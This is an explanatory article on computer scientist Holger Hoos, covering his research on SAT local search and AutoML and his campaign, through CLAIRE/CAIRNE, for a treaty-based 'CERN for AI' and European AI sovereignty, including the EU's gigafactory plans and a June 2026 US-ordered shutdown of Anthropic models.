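# Holger Hoos on a CERN for AI and European AI sovereignty

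## Who is Holger Hoos, and what has he worked on?

Holger H. Hoos is a German-Canadian computer scientist who is professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at RWTH Aachen University in Germany and professor of machine learning at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Computer scientists know him mainly for software that designs and tunes other software. He has also become known to a wider public in Europe by calling on the continent to build a large, publicly funded AI research centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and to stop depending on AI from a few foreign companies. He chairs the board of CAIRNE, the Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe, which he co-founded in 2018 as CLAIRE.

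Hoos comes from Frankfurt and earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Darmstadt with the thesis *Stochastic Local Search* (1998). He did part of that research at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, where he later taught full-time from 2000 to 2016 before moving to Leiden. According to RWTH Aachen University's *Media Coverage Information Package*, a press kit from September 2025, he won a Humboldt Professorship in November 2021 and began building a research group in Aachen in January 2022. The award, worth 5 million euros, is Germany's most valuable research prize. The biography on his website, *General information*, also lists an adjunct post in Vancouver and the presidency of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI).

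### Stochastic local search

The thesis deals with problems that have a finite number of candidate answers, but far too many to try one by one. Its main test case is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can be given values that satisfy every logical condition in a list. Computer scientists know how to translate a huge class of other problems into SAT, including planning and scheduling, so a good method for SAT can be used on those problems too.

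Suppose three colleagues, Ann, Ben and Cem, are invited to a meeting tomorrow, and seven rules govern who comes. One rule requires at least one of them to come. Each of the other six requires one person to come if another does, so Ben must come if Ann does, Ann must come if Ben does, and so on for every pair. Of the eight possible attendance lists, only the one with all three names satisfies every rule. Checking eight lists by hand takes a minute, but with 100 people there would be about 10^30 lists.

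Local search starts from some list of people and adds or removes one person at a time to break fewer rules. Suppose it starts with nobody, which breaks one rule. Adding Ann breaks two, since she is there without Ben and without Cem, and adding Ben or Cem instead is just as bad. An algorithm that always makes the best available change will add someone, remove them again because that is the best next move, and repeat this forever. To escape this loop, the algorithm occasionally picks a broken rule at random and adds or removes one of the people in it, whether or not this helps. With only Ann on the list, it might pick "if Ann comes, so does Ben" and add Ben. Two rules are still broken, but both now concern Cem, and adding Cem fixes them.

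Hoos proved that one algorithm with random steps of this kind has a chance of finding a solution, if one exists, that approaches certainty the longer it runs. He also proved that several newer algorithms lacked this property and could get stuck permanently. When he fixed this problem in two of them, their performance improved significantly.

Another result is that the time a search takes to solve a hard problem roughly follows an exponential distribution, as radioactive decay does. If *m* is the average run time, the chance of finishing by time *t* is about 1 − e^(−t/m). A search that has already run for an hour therefore has about the same expected time remaining as one that has just begun, so restarting it doesn't help. Running independent copies in parallel does help, because the first of *k* copies finishes after *m*/*k* on average. For example, a search that averages 100 seconds on one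 machine averages about 10 seconds on ten.

### Programming by optimisation

Designing a search algorithm involves many small decisions, such as how often to move at random or when to restart. Programmers tend to make these decisions by intuition and a few trials, then discard the alternatives. In *Programming By Optimization* (2012), Hoos argued that programmers should keep the alternatives, write more of them, and have a computer find the combination that works best for a given task.

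His group in Vancouver had stumbled on the idea in 2007. A colleague, Domagoj Babić, had written a SAT solver, SPEAR, to check software for errors, but could not find good settings for it by hand. The team used ParamILS, a program that automatically searches through another program's settings. Its settings beat Babić's so clearly that he made more of SPEAR's design choices adjustable, including some he had tried and abandoned. SPEAR then had 26 parameters and 8.34 × 10^17 possible configurations. Trying them all at one second each would take about 26 billion years. ParamILS found a configuration that made SPEAR more than 500 times as fast on the software-checking problems as the default, which Babić had tuned with considerable effort. The tuned solver won its category in a competition that year, helped by components that had seemed useless in the manual trials.

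The factor of 500 applies to one kind of input and is measured against one person's hand-tuning. The optimiser chose a different configuration of SPEAR for checking hardware. Hoos sees this as an advantage, because the same source code can yield a different program for each use if someone can supply typical inputs to optimise on. In the full version of the method, developers mark the choices they have left open in their code, a first tool turns the marks into adjustable parameters, and a second tool tests many versions and fixes the choices that perform best. These choices may affect only how well the program runs, not whether its answer is correct.

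Hoos graded the practice from level 0, where one only tunes the settings that existing software offers, to level 4, where developers leave open every choice they cannot convincingly justify. Even at level 0, automatic tuning sped up CPLEX, IBM's widely used commercial optimisation software, by a factor of up to 52.

### AutoML and Auto-WEKA

Machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data, presents its users with the same difficulty. They must choose among dozens of learning algorithms, and then choose the algorithm's hyperparameters, the settings that govern how it learns, such as how deep a decision tree may grow. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, hands these choices to software. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, a paper that Hoos wrote with them and Kevin Leyton-Brown, treated the choice of algorithm and the choice of settings as a single problem:

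$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\ \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\ \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

Here $A^{(j)}$ is one of the available algorithms, $\lambda$ is a setting from that algorithm's range $\Lambda^{(j)}$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, in this case the share of examples the trained model misclassifies. One cuts the data into *k* equal parts, trains on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been left out once. The solution is the pair of algorithm and setting with the lowest average error.

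A small example with invented numbers shows why it helps to search for an algorithm and its settings at the same time. A spam filter can use one of two algorithms, each with two possible settings, and the data come in three parts.

| Algorithm and setting | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, 1 neighbour | 12% | 15% | 12% | 13% |
| Nearest neighbours, 5 neighbours (default) | 9% | 12% | 9% | 10% |
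| Decision tree, depth 2 (default) | 11% | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Decision tree, depth 8 | 8% | 7% | 9% | 8% |

Someone who first compares the algorithms on their default settings will choose nearest neighbours, try to tune it, and stay at 10%. They will miss the best option, the deep tree at 8%, because they have already discarded the tree algorithm.

With four candidates, one can test them all, but Auto-WEKA had to search everything in WEKA, a free machine-learning package: 39 classification algorithms, some of which combine others, and methods for selecting which columns of the data to use. Together these had 786 hyperparameters. Even with at most ten values for each, there would be more than 10^47 combinations.

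Auto-WEKA searches this space by Bayesian optimisation. It builds a statistical model of how error depends on the settings, uses the model to choose the next candidate, tests it, and updates the model with the result. In the better of the paper's two versions, the model gives each untested candidate a predicted error $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. If $c_{\min}$ is the lowest error so far, the improvement to expect from testing the candidate is

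$$\sigma\,[\,u\,\Phi(u) + \varphi(u)\,], \qquad u = \frac{c_{\min} - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. Say the best error so far is 8%. One candidate has a predicted error of 7.9% with an uncertainty of 0.1 points, another a predicted error of 9% with an uncertainty of 3 points. The formula gives about 0.11 points for the first and 0.76 for the second. The second is the one to test: it will probably turn out worse, but it could turn out much better.

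Thornton and colleagues ran Auto-WEKA on 21 datasets, with between 420 and 50,000 training examples each, and compared it with two other methods. One tried all 39 algorithms on default settings and kept the best. The other also tried random settings from a grid, and used about 400 processor hours per dataset, compared with 120 for Auto-WEKA. Auto-WEKA beat the random search on 20 of the 21 datasets on the cross-validation error in the formula. On unseen test data, it beat both methods on 15 datasets, tied on three and lost on three.

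The drop from 20 to 15 reflects overfitting, because a search through so many combinations will find some that suit the training data by luck. On a small set of German credit records, Auto-WEKA's error rose from 19.6% in cross-validation to 28.3% on the test data, slightly worse than the 27.3% of the best algorithm on default settings. Overfitting is less likely on large datasets, and a version of Auto-WEKA came first on each of the 11 largest. On a reduced version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it cut the test error from 64.5% to 55.9%. This is a real improvement, but the classifier is still poor, and a search cannot do better than the best method in its search space.

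In 2023 the paper won a test-of-time award from SIGKDD, the main professional society for data mining. The Humboldt Foundation's *Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for Artificial Intelligence 2022* names IBM and Amazon among the companies that use Hoos's work on AutoML commercially. It explains that such tools automatically prepare data, select algorithms and tune settings, so that people with less training in the field can build a working system. According to RWTH Aachen University's 2025 press kit, his group also aims to cut the resources that AI methods need.

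### Language models and automated reasoning

Most people now encounter AI through large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable values. Its developers train it on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". To write a paragraph, it repeatedly predicts and adds a word or part of a word. Further training makes it a useful assistant. But it produces true sentences and plausible false ones by the same process, and nothing in the prediction step distinguishes them.

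Automated reasoning derives new statements from explicit ones by fixed logical rules. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cem, we could add an eighth rule that the room holds only two people. If Ann comes, Ben and Cem must come as well, and the room is too small. If she stays away, they must stay away too, since neither may come without her, and the meeting is empty. Both cases fail, so no list can work, and anyone can check each step of the argument. Local search could never establish this, because it would keep changing the list forever. *SAT and Constraint Satisfaction*, a textbook chapter on such methods, classes them as incomplete for that reason.

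Chip designers use SAT solvers in this way. They encode a circuit and its specification as one formula, whose solutions correspond to bugs. A local search can find bugs quickly, but only a complete solver can prove that there are none up to a given size. Somebody has to state the problem exactly before the solver can start, and a hard formula may take too long to solve. A language model accepts a vague request in plain English but doesn't guarantee that its answer is correct. Hoos's later criticism of language models is based on this difference. The two kinds of program can also be combined, so that a language model proposes an answer and a reasoning program checks it.

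### From CLAIRE to CAIRNE

On 10 April 2018, as European governments were beginning to worry about AI, 25 countries pledged to cooperate on it and increase their funding for it. Two weeks later the European Commission published a preliminary strategy. On 18 June Hoos launched CLAIRE with Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). According to DFKI's press release for the launch, *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action*, 600 experts had signed the founding letter, including 102 fellows of EurAI.

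In their letter *A European Vision for AI*, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek called for a network of laboratories across Europe, some of them regional centres of excellence, and a central hub with a large computing centre, robotics laboratories and technical staff. The hub would have no permanent scientific staff, and researchers would visit for limited periods. The three took CERN as their model for a shared facility with a worldwide reputation, but wanted a more distributed structure and closer ties with industry. They also called for an "AI manifesto" on the limits of responsible use, covering both human-level AI and specialised systems. They deliberately left organisation and financing open, which made the letter easy to sign but gave governments no budget to decide on.

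Their slogan was "all of AI, all of Europe", and they focused on human-centred AI, meaning AI that extends human abilities and makes up for human weaknesses without replacing people. "All of AI" was a pointed phrase in 2018, when machine learning was drawing most of the attention. One signatory, Luc De Raedt of KU Leuven, argued in DFKI's press release that "truly intelligent machines should not only learn but also reason", and gave the example of self-driving cars, which have to reason about traffic regulations.

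It also set CLAIRE apart from a rival that was eight weeks older. In an open letter of 24 April, ELLIS (2018), the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, had proposed an intergovernmental organisation for machine learning and the fields it drives. ELLIS wanted laboratories at the strongest academic sites, each with about 100 million euros for infrastructure and a yearly budget rising to 30 million. They would hire top researchers permanently, on terms good enough to keep them from leaving for the United States. CLAIRE instead wanted to cover every branch of AI and have a hub full of visitors. The ELLIS signatories later added a note to their letter defending their narrower focus, arguing that learning-based methods were driving the current revolution and offered the best chance of reaching human-level general intelligence. The two groups still endorsed each other's proposals,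 and Stix (2021), a survey of the EU's AI landscape, reports that their supporters agreed to push jointly for shared computing "at Google scale".

CLAIRE grew quickly, and by June 2020 its research network had 375 groups and institutes in 35 countries, according to its website. The association, now called CAIRNE, gives its latest figures as over 500 groups in 39 countries and more than 4,000 individual supporters. It has been a non-profit under Belgian law since January 2020. After using the name "CLAIRE" for five years without dispute, the association learned that it was somebody's trademark, and on its lawyers' advice changed the acronym but kept the full name. L3S, a German research centre and member, dates the switch to 1 October 2024.

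CLAIRE has a solid record as a network and a lobby. Nine European governments and more than 30 scientific associations sent it official letters of support. It helped negotiate the creation of Adra, an association that represents AI, data and robotics in a partnership with the European Commission, and Irgens became one of Adra's vice-presidents. Hoos led VISION, the project that coordinated the four European networks of AI excellence centres set up in 2020. In 2021 CLAIRE and ELLIS shared the German AI Innovation Prize, worth 100,000 euros.

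CLAIRE's influence on policy is harder to judge. When the Commission presented its white paper on AI in February 2020, CLAIRE said in DFKI's *CLAIRE, the world’s largest network for artificial intelligence research* that the plan adopted "all key parts" of its vision. That was generous, since CLAIRE had told *The Economist* in a memo that merely funding networks of existing groups was insufficient and that Europe needed a central hub. The networks received funding, but the hub has not been built, and Hoos has since made it the centre of his campaign for a CERN for AI.

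## What is his "CERN for AI", and why does he say the EU has not built it?

Hoos wants a group of European countries to found an AI research centre by treaty and fund it only with public money. The centre would be in one place, where scientists from every member country would work for a while before going home. Twelve countries set up CERN along these lines in 1954. The European Commission has described its own AI programmes as "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos and Morten Irgens, his deputy on the board of CAIRNE, reply that the Commission has used the name without adopting the features that made CERN work.

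### From a hub to a CERN

Stix credits the phrase "CERN for AI" to the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called in 2017 for an international laboratory that would do ambitious basic research and share the results worldwide. Her survey lists CLAIRE's founding letter as a separate proposal. CLAIRE's founders also began lobbying for their own centre in 2017, according to *How to lobby for large international science projects*, Rüland's summary of her research on the campaign.

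CLAIRE says on its web page *CERN for AI* that the idea has been one of its signature elements since 2018. In its early papers, though, CLAIRE mostly wrote of a "hub". Hoos and colleagues wanted the hub to have "CERN-like infrastructure", and in a short summary of the plan CLAIRE mentioned CERN only to indicate the cost. In 2020 Hoos described to Times Higher Education a Cern-like institute with up to 800 researchers, and by 2022 he was asking for "a CERN for AI". Others proposed their own versions around that time. In *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence*, Renda (2024) lists CLAIRE's plan next to a "CERN for AI in Science", which the Commission's scientific advisers had proposed that March.

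Hoos and Irgens now write that thousands of scientists have been calling for a CERN for AI for "nearly ten years", which is an exaggeration. According to CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe* (2023), over 2,100 experts supported CLAIRE's letter within ninety days, but that was in 2018, and they were backing a network of laboratories with a hub attached.

The plan has also changed. In 2018 CLAIRE expected industry to pay part of the cost. In January 2024 Hoos was calling for a European Manhattan Project, as Science|Business' *Call for the EU to build publicly funded cutting-edge artificial intelligence* (2024) reported, in which scientists would leave their teaching and other research for a few years to build a European AI model together at a single location. He thought the organisation might be a joint undertaking, a type of EU body the Commission sets up with partners such as governments or companies.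 Two years later he and Irgens were insisting on a treaty, with no industry money and no control by the Commission. Visiting researchers are the only feature that has stayed the same.

### Scale and focus

In October 2023 Hoos and Irgens argued in a viewpoint for Science|Business, a news service on research policy, that the EU's approach to AI was failing. In February 2020 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had set out to attract 20 billion euros a year in AI investment over the next decade. Less than four years later, Europe had fallen further behind the United States and China despite its excellent universities and researchers. They blamed "a lack of scale and focus". In their account, the Commission hands its money back to the member states through many modest projects, hardly coordinates these with national programmes, and hopes they will add up to something big. American companies,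 by contrast, put large teams, specialised computers and enormous amounts of data behind a few clear goals.

Concentrating funding matters more in AI than in many other fields. A Commission spokesperson told Science|Business that the EU planned to invest a billion euros a year in AI. If it split the money among 50 projects with ten partners each, every partner would receive 2 million euros a year, enough for perhaps twenty researchers and some equipment. That is generous for a university group and would produce good papers. But training a large language model takes thousands of chips working on the same job for weeks, and 500 separate grants would not provide a machine that large. Hoos complained that people in the Commission thought "one or two, maybe three" ordinary EU research projects would be enough. Such projects typically receive tens of millions of euros.

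In the 2023 statement they prepared for CLAIRE, Hoos and Irgens compared the situation to the race to sequence the human genome. In their account, a single company, Celera Genomics, set out to sequence it for profit, and governments responded with a massive public effort to keep the knowledge open. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the public project began in 1990, eight years before Celera existed, and about twenty centres in six countries shared the sequencing. The project is a good precedent for large-scale public funding, but not for a single site.

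Another difficulty with the diagnosis is that the American companies Hoos and Irgens cite as examples of scale and focus grew on private capital, and no public laboratory built their models. Europe's shortage of venture capital could therefore explain much of the gap. Hoos doubts that European firms such as Mistral AI will ever have the money to compete with the American giants, so he wants the public to pay for the underlying model and companies to build products on it.

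### Six attributes of CERN

In a second viewpoint, from early 2026, Hoos and Irgens listed six attributes that CAIRNE considers essential to CERN's success. According to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they drew on a CAIRNE report from December 2025. They wrote more about what each attribute did for physics than about what it would do for AI, but most of the parallels are easy to see.

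CERN rests on an international treaty, which gives it political legitimacy and financial stability. A government that has ratified such a treaty must withdraw formally, which its partners will notice, and cannot let the centre lapse by leaving it out of the next budget. A treaty organisation can also admit countries outside the EU as equals. In its 2023 statement, CLAIRE named the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway as countries whose support it wanted.

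The treaty also secures substantial funding over decades. Physicists need this because a collider takes many years to plan and build. An AI centre would need it to keep replacing its main instrument, a computer whose chips would be out of date within a few years. A large one-off grant would not fund these repeated replacements.

CERN is independent of industry, of any single country and of bodies such as the Commission, and it takes only public funding. In AI, a company that paid for the computers could expect a say in what the researchers train on them, or early access to the results. The same funding rule would protect the centre from this, but it would also turn away the investors with the most money.

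Each member country sends two delegates to CERN's governing body, one scientific and one political. Hoos and Irgens want the same balance for AI. The scientists can object when politicians favour a project for prestige, and the political delegates know what their governments will pay for.

CERN also concentrates people, money and equipment in one place, which creates the critical mass to tackle problems that no single group could handle. A famous laboratory normally draws the best people away from weaker ones. Hoos had raised this problem with I/O Magazine (2018) when CLAIRE was a few months old, saying that an elite institute of that kind would rob European countries of their leading AI researchers. The sixth attribute addresses it by having researchers come to CERN for varying periods and then take what they have learned back to their universities and companies.

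### What the EU has built so far

In 2024 von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN". In February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, she said she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (Research Professional News, 2025) reported that the money would come through InvestAI, a plan for 200 billion euros of investment, with 20 billion from the EU and the rest from industry and other sources. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that had published its own plan for a CERN for AI, called the sum "very promising" but still had questions about where the facilities would be and how they would be run.

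The main result is the AI Gigafactories, very large computing sites that the EU plans to fund jointly with private investors. The Commission opened the tender for up to seven sites on 30 July 2026. According to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, the public share is just over 10 billion euros, including matching funds from member states, and the EU hopes to attract another 20 billion in private money. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, notes that only about 1 billion euros had been committed at that point and that the chips will still be American.

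These sites have almost none of the six attributes. They exist under an EU regulation from early 2026, with no treaty. Private investors are to supply about two thirds of the money. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender as prescribing a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", so each site will have to support itself with revenue from customers. The Commission expects a site to cost at least 4 to 5 billion euros, which is substantial, but the resources will be spread across seven locations instead of concentrated in one. A gigafactory provides computing power but has no scientific programme of its own and no visiting researchers who later return home.

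Hoos and Irgens are right about the name, but the Commission has a better case on the substance than they acknowledge. According to Rüland, CLAIRE's founders wanted a CERN for AI because Europe's top researchers needed a place to come together and agree on priorities, and because they needed more hardware. Gigafactories, largely funded by others, could meet much of the need for hardware if scientists can afford to use them.

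RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is the Commission's plan for AI in research and is meant to meet the first need. Hoos and Irgens dismiss it as largely a bundle of calls for EU research grants. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association likewise called it "a process rather than a structure" in Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. Kurt Deketelaere, head of the League of European Research Universities, found the plan "quite visionary" but said its success would depend on money. A project named SCIANCE will support RAISE by drawing up a research agenda and coordinating work across Europe, according to the German science news service idw. This work is useful, but Hoos has criticised such coordination between scattered groups since 2023.

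### Two other blueprints

The most detailed alternative is *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Despite its title, it proposes an institution modelled mainly on ARPA, the American defence research agency. ARPA hires programme directors for a few years, gives each a budget and an ambitious goal, and lets them fund whoever can help. The proposed institution would run most research this way, through universities and companies across Europe, with in-house teams for sensitive work and for training large models. It would accept that nine out of ten programmes might miss their goals if the tenth had a large enough effect. At least a quarter of the staff and computing budget would be reserved for basic research on making AI reliable, because quick applications would otherwise use up those resources.

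The other proposal came from CERN itself. In June 2025 it answered a Commission consultation on AI in science together with three other treaty-based research organisations: the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), the European Southern Observatory (ESO) and the Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL), a neutron research centre. Their response, *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), recommended a research council and a federation of centres, some of them inside organisations like these four. The centres would work with CAIRNE and ELLIS and use the EU's computing sites. The response also asked the Commission to guarantee scientists access to those sites.

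| | Hoos and CAIRNE | Centre for Future Generations | CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Big science in AI, to restore European control over the technology | Trustworthy general-purpose AI and its applications | AI for use in the sciences |
| Legal basis | New treaty | EU joint undertaking | Left open |
| Money | Public only | EU, member countries and companies | No sum or split named |
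| Control | A scientific and a political delegate per country | Board of member countries, with two expert boards | AI Research Council |
| Site | One | One for researchers, one to five for computers | Several centres |

*CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, separates where researchers work from where the computers are. This is sensible because researchers benefit from working near each other, while computers can go wherever electricity is cheap. The think tank agrees with Hoos that member countries should have the final say. Unlike him, it wants companies involved from the start, because Europe has often failed to turn research into products.

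CERN did not recommend a CERN for AI in Hoos's sense, which is awkward for him. But the four organisations were answering a narrower question, and they had an interest in the answer because they would be obvious hosts for the new centres.

### What it would cost

Cost estimates for the plan have varied widely. CLAIRE's early summary put the total at about ten times the cost of an EU flagship research project. Each flagship received about a billion euros over ten years, so the plan would have cost about 10 billion over a decade, or a billion a year, which is close to CERN's annual budget of roughly 1.3 billion. In January 2024 Hoos spoke of "small billions" for salaries and computers. By July a Euractiv headline, listed in Rüland's references, had reported von der Leyen's nod to a CERN for AI proposal costing 100 billion euros.

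American companies now spend far more. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (*Fortune*, October 2026) reports that Amazon plans about 220 billion dollars of capital spending in 2026. That is about 193 billion euros, or 530 million euros a day, at the exchange rate in the Associated Press's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

| | Billion euros | Equivalent in Amazon's 2026 capital spending |
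|---|---|---|
| CERN, one year | 1.3 | 2½ days |
| CLAIRE's early plan, ten years | 10 | 19 days |
| Public money for gigafactories, July 2026 tender | 10 | 19 days |
| EU funding announced in February 2025 | 20 | 38 days |
| Centre for Future Generations' plan, first three years | 30–35 | 57–66 days |
| CERN for AI proposal in the July 2024 headline | 100 | 189 days |

Amazon's total includes warehouses, and the company rents most of its computers to customers, so the total is not comparable to a research budget. Still, a project with CERN's budget could not outspend such companies. Hoos says he does not want to copy them. He believes smaller, carefully chosen datasets and added logical reasoning would get Europe further, and points to the German translation company DeepL, which competed successfully with Google by using better data. But in the 2023 viewpoint, he and Irgens wrote that "sheer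 scale" had made the American breakthroughs possible. If so, a few billion euros will buy a very good research centre, but not a rival to the leading models.

In November 2025 Hoos was one of 29 contributors to a more ambitious plan, published by Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* estimates that the EU has 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States controls about 75% and China 15%. It proposes that countries other than these two with strong AI research, in Europe and beyond, pool their computers. It judges that this would probably be enough to produce a frontier model within a few years, but that keeping up afterwards would take much more investment. It cites as precedents both CERN and Airbus, a commercial aircraft manufacturer.

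### Concentration, speed and pay

ELLIS, the rival network, has opposed a central site from the start. Nuria Oliver, then on its board, told Times Higher Education that it wanted something closer to EMBL, which has laboratories in several countries. Her colleague Daniela Diaconu argued that people now expect too many different things from AI for any single organisation to deliver. Critics Rüland interviewed added that physicists have to gather around a collider, whereas AI researchers can use a computer from anywhere. ELLIS also had a practical motive, since EU funding for AI was limited and a hub would have taken much of it.

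In 2022 Hoos told Scholl, in *We need a CERN for AI in Europe*, that he wanted a network of computers, with a large one at European level, smaller ones in each country and more at individual universities. His case for a single site is instead about people and publicity. He argues that people exchange ideas more easily when they are close together, and that a large enough centre would make headlines and attract talent from all over the world. Both arguments are plausible, and leading companies do gather their researchers in a few offices. But neither he nor Irgens has shown how much a shared building, the main difference between their plan and its rivals, would add to a well-funded network with shared computers.

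A treaty also takes time. Konrad Seifert, who has retraced CERN's founding, counts almost four and a half years from the first proposal in December 1949 to full ratification. By comparison, ChatGPT is only four years old. The Centre for Future Generations prefers a joint undertaking partly because the EU can set one up under existing law. Hoos and Irgens would save some time by starting with a coalition of willing countries, without waiting for all 27 EU members. The EU's own route has also been slow. The Commission took 17 months to get from von der Leyen's speech in Paris to the gigafactory tender.

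No public centre could match industry salaries. Hoos hopes that enough good people are "not solely motivated by money", and says that every one of his doctoral students could earn far more at an American company. His students are not a representative sample, because those who cared most about pay had already left. His stronger argument is that industry also offers good data, large computers and many excellent colleagues. A well-equipped centre could provide all three, and people who would turn down a university post might then accept a salary below what industry pays.

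Officials in Brussels have a more basic worry, that similar European projects have struggled before. Quaero, a Franco-German search engine from the 2000s, never threatened Google, and Gaia-X, a European answer to Amazon's cloud services, ran into long delays. Hoos responds by citing Airbus, CERN and the Apollo programme, and argues that no technology giant would have got started with so much caution. He told Science|Business that he worries about European bureaucracy stifling the project, but worries more about Europe's growing dependence on foreign technology.

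## Why does he want Europe to have its own AI, and what kind?

Hoos believes that if Europe buys its AI abroad, it will gradually lose the power to run its own affairs. He and Irgens have argued since 2023 that AI is becoming part of every industry and public service, and that Europe is losing control of its economy, culture and politics because a few foreign companies develop and control the technology.

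### From dependence to loss of control

In the 2023 statement that Hoos and Irgens prepared, CLAIRE compared AI to electricity, computers and the internet, but said that AI, unlike them, "deeply incorporates societal values". When a chatbot helps pupils with their history homework, for example, its developers' choices influence which events its answers emphasise. This is the cultural part of the argument, and Japan shares the concern. According to Science|Business, it found American models too focused on English, and one of its national institutes trained a model purely on Japanese text.

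In 2023, Hoos named Microsoft and Google as the companies that control the technology. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he said that small and medium-sized firms would otherwise have to buy from such giants. The leaders have since changed, but they are still American. In June 2026, Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, three professors at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, named Anthropic and OpenAI as the frontrunners and put Microsoft among the companies struggling to keep up.

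CLAIRE said that technological dependence "quickly and necessarily" leads to economic and geopolitical dependence, and it also mentioned cybersecurity and defence. "Necessarily" is too strong, because the makers of the most advanced chips all depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, without having come under Dutch control. A buyer is vulnerable when the supplier can stop delivering and the buyer has neither an alternative nor anything to withhold in return.

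In early 2026, Hoos and Irgens wrote in *The European Commission is playing with words* that Europe had become "a technological vassal of a few major US technology companies". A medieval vassal held land from a lord in return for loyalty and service, and could live well on it, but the lord set the terms. Cerra recounts in *Beyond Harari's either-or* that the historian Yuval Noah Harari used the same image in August 2026, but warned of Europe becoming a vassal of the United States itself. Unlike companies, which generally want to keep their customers, a government may have other priorities.

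Hoos has mostly spoken of China as a competitor. When he promoted CLAIRE in Leiden University's *Europe loses AI battle* (2018), the complaint was that China and the United States were both investing billions and luring researchers away with high salaries and excellent facilities. In 2024, Science|Business summarised his aim as avoiding dependence on American and Chinese technology giants, but he named only Microsoft's and Google's models as ones Europe should not be "forced to use".

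### Computing power and American money

The EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States has 75%, according to the European Commission's *Eine europäische Strategie für künstliche Intelligenz in der Wissenschaft* (2025). The blueprint Hoos contributed to gives similar figures. The EU produces about a sixth of the world's economic output, so its share of computing is less than a third of its share of output. Even computers in Europe may not be under European control. The chip designer Nvidia has been promoting "sovereign" data centres to European leaders, but The Innovator's *Focus On AI* points out that these would run on Nvidia's chips and software, which remain subject to American law.

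American companies are also building in Europe. In February 2024 Microsoft announced an investment of 3.2 billion euros in German data centres and AI, according to EUbusiness' *Microsoft to invest EUR 3.2bn in Germany Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It planned a centre in the Rhineland, the region around Aachen. In *Changing Over From Coal to AI*, JARA, the research alliance between RWTH Aachen and the Jülich research centre, expected this to give AI in the region a significant boost. Hoos discussed both the investment and his CERN for AI in an RWTH interview that month, according to RWTH Aachen's *Informationspaket für Interviewanfragen mit Professor Holger H. Hoos*. The two are related because a Microsoft data centre brings investment and computing power to the Rhineland but remains under Microsoft's control.

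In January 2025 President Trump unveiled Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend 500 billion dollars on AI infrastructure, 100 billion of it immediately. A month earlier the European Commission had chosen seven sites for AI supercomputers, at a total cost of 1.5 billion euros. In *Trump's $500B AI plan is 'slap in the face' for Europe* (Haeck, 2025), Hoos said the European sum was "several orders of magnitude" smaller and showed a lack of ambition. The full American plan was about 320 times as large, or two and a half orders of magnitude, and the immediate 100 billion was about 65 times as large. But Hoos was comparing private American money with public European money. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Haeck that Europe has no technology giants that could raise capital on this scale, which is a reason either to spend public money or to give up the race.

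A week later the radio station Deutschlandfunk interviewed Hoos about Europe's niche in AI, and in July he commented in the newspaper *Handelsblatt* on Trump's AI Action Plan. MLex's *Trump's AI plan throws a wrench into EU's tech sovereignty ambitions* describes the plan as an attempt to export the whole range of American AI technology and make allies reliant on it, which is the dependence Hoos had warned about.

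### The June 2026 shutdown

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after the US government, citing national security, ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the company disabled them for all customers. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The models are particularly good at finding weaknesses in software, according to Kaufmann (2026) in the Deutsche Welle article *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*.

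The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had worked with Anthropic during that time to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. It had also asked OpenAI to release its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners.

The shutdown is the best evidence so far for Hoos's argument. European customers lost a service overnight because of a decision they had no say in. But a government made that decision, which hurt the company too. Hoos and CLAIRE had warned of geopolitical dependence, but they mostly wrote about profit-driven companies, which turned out to be the lesser danger. The shutdown was also brief, and customers could switch to other models.

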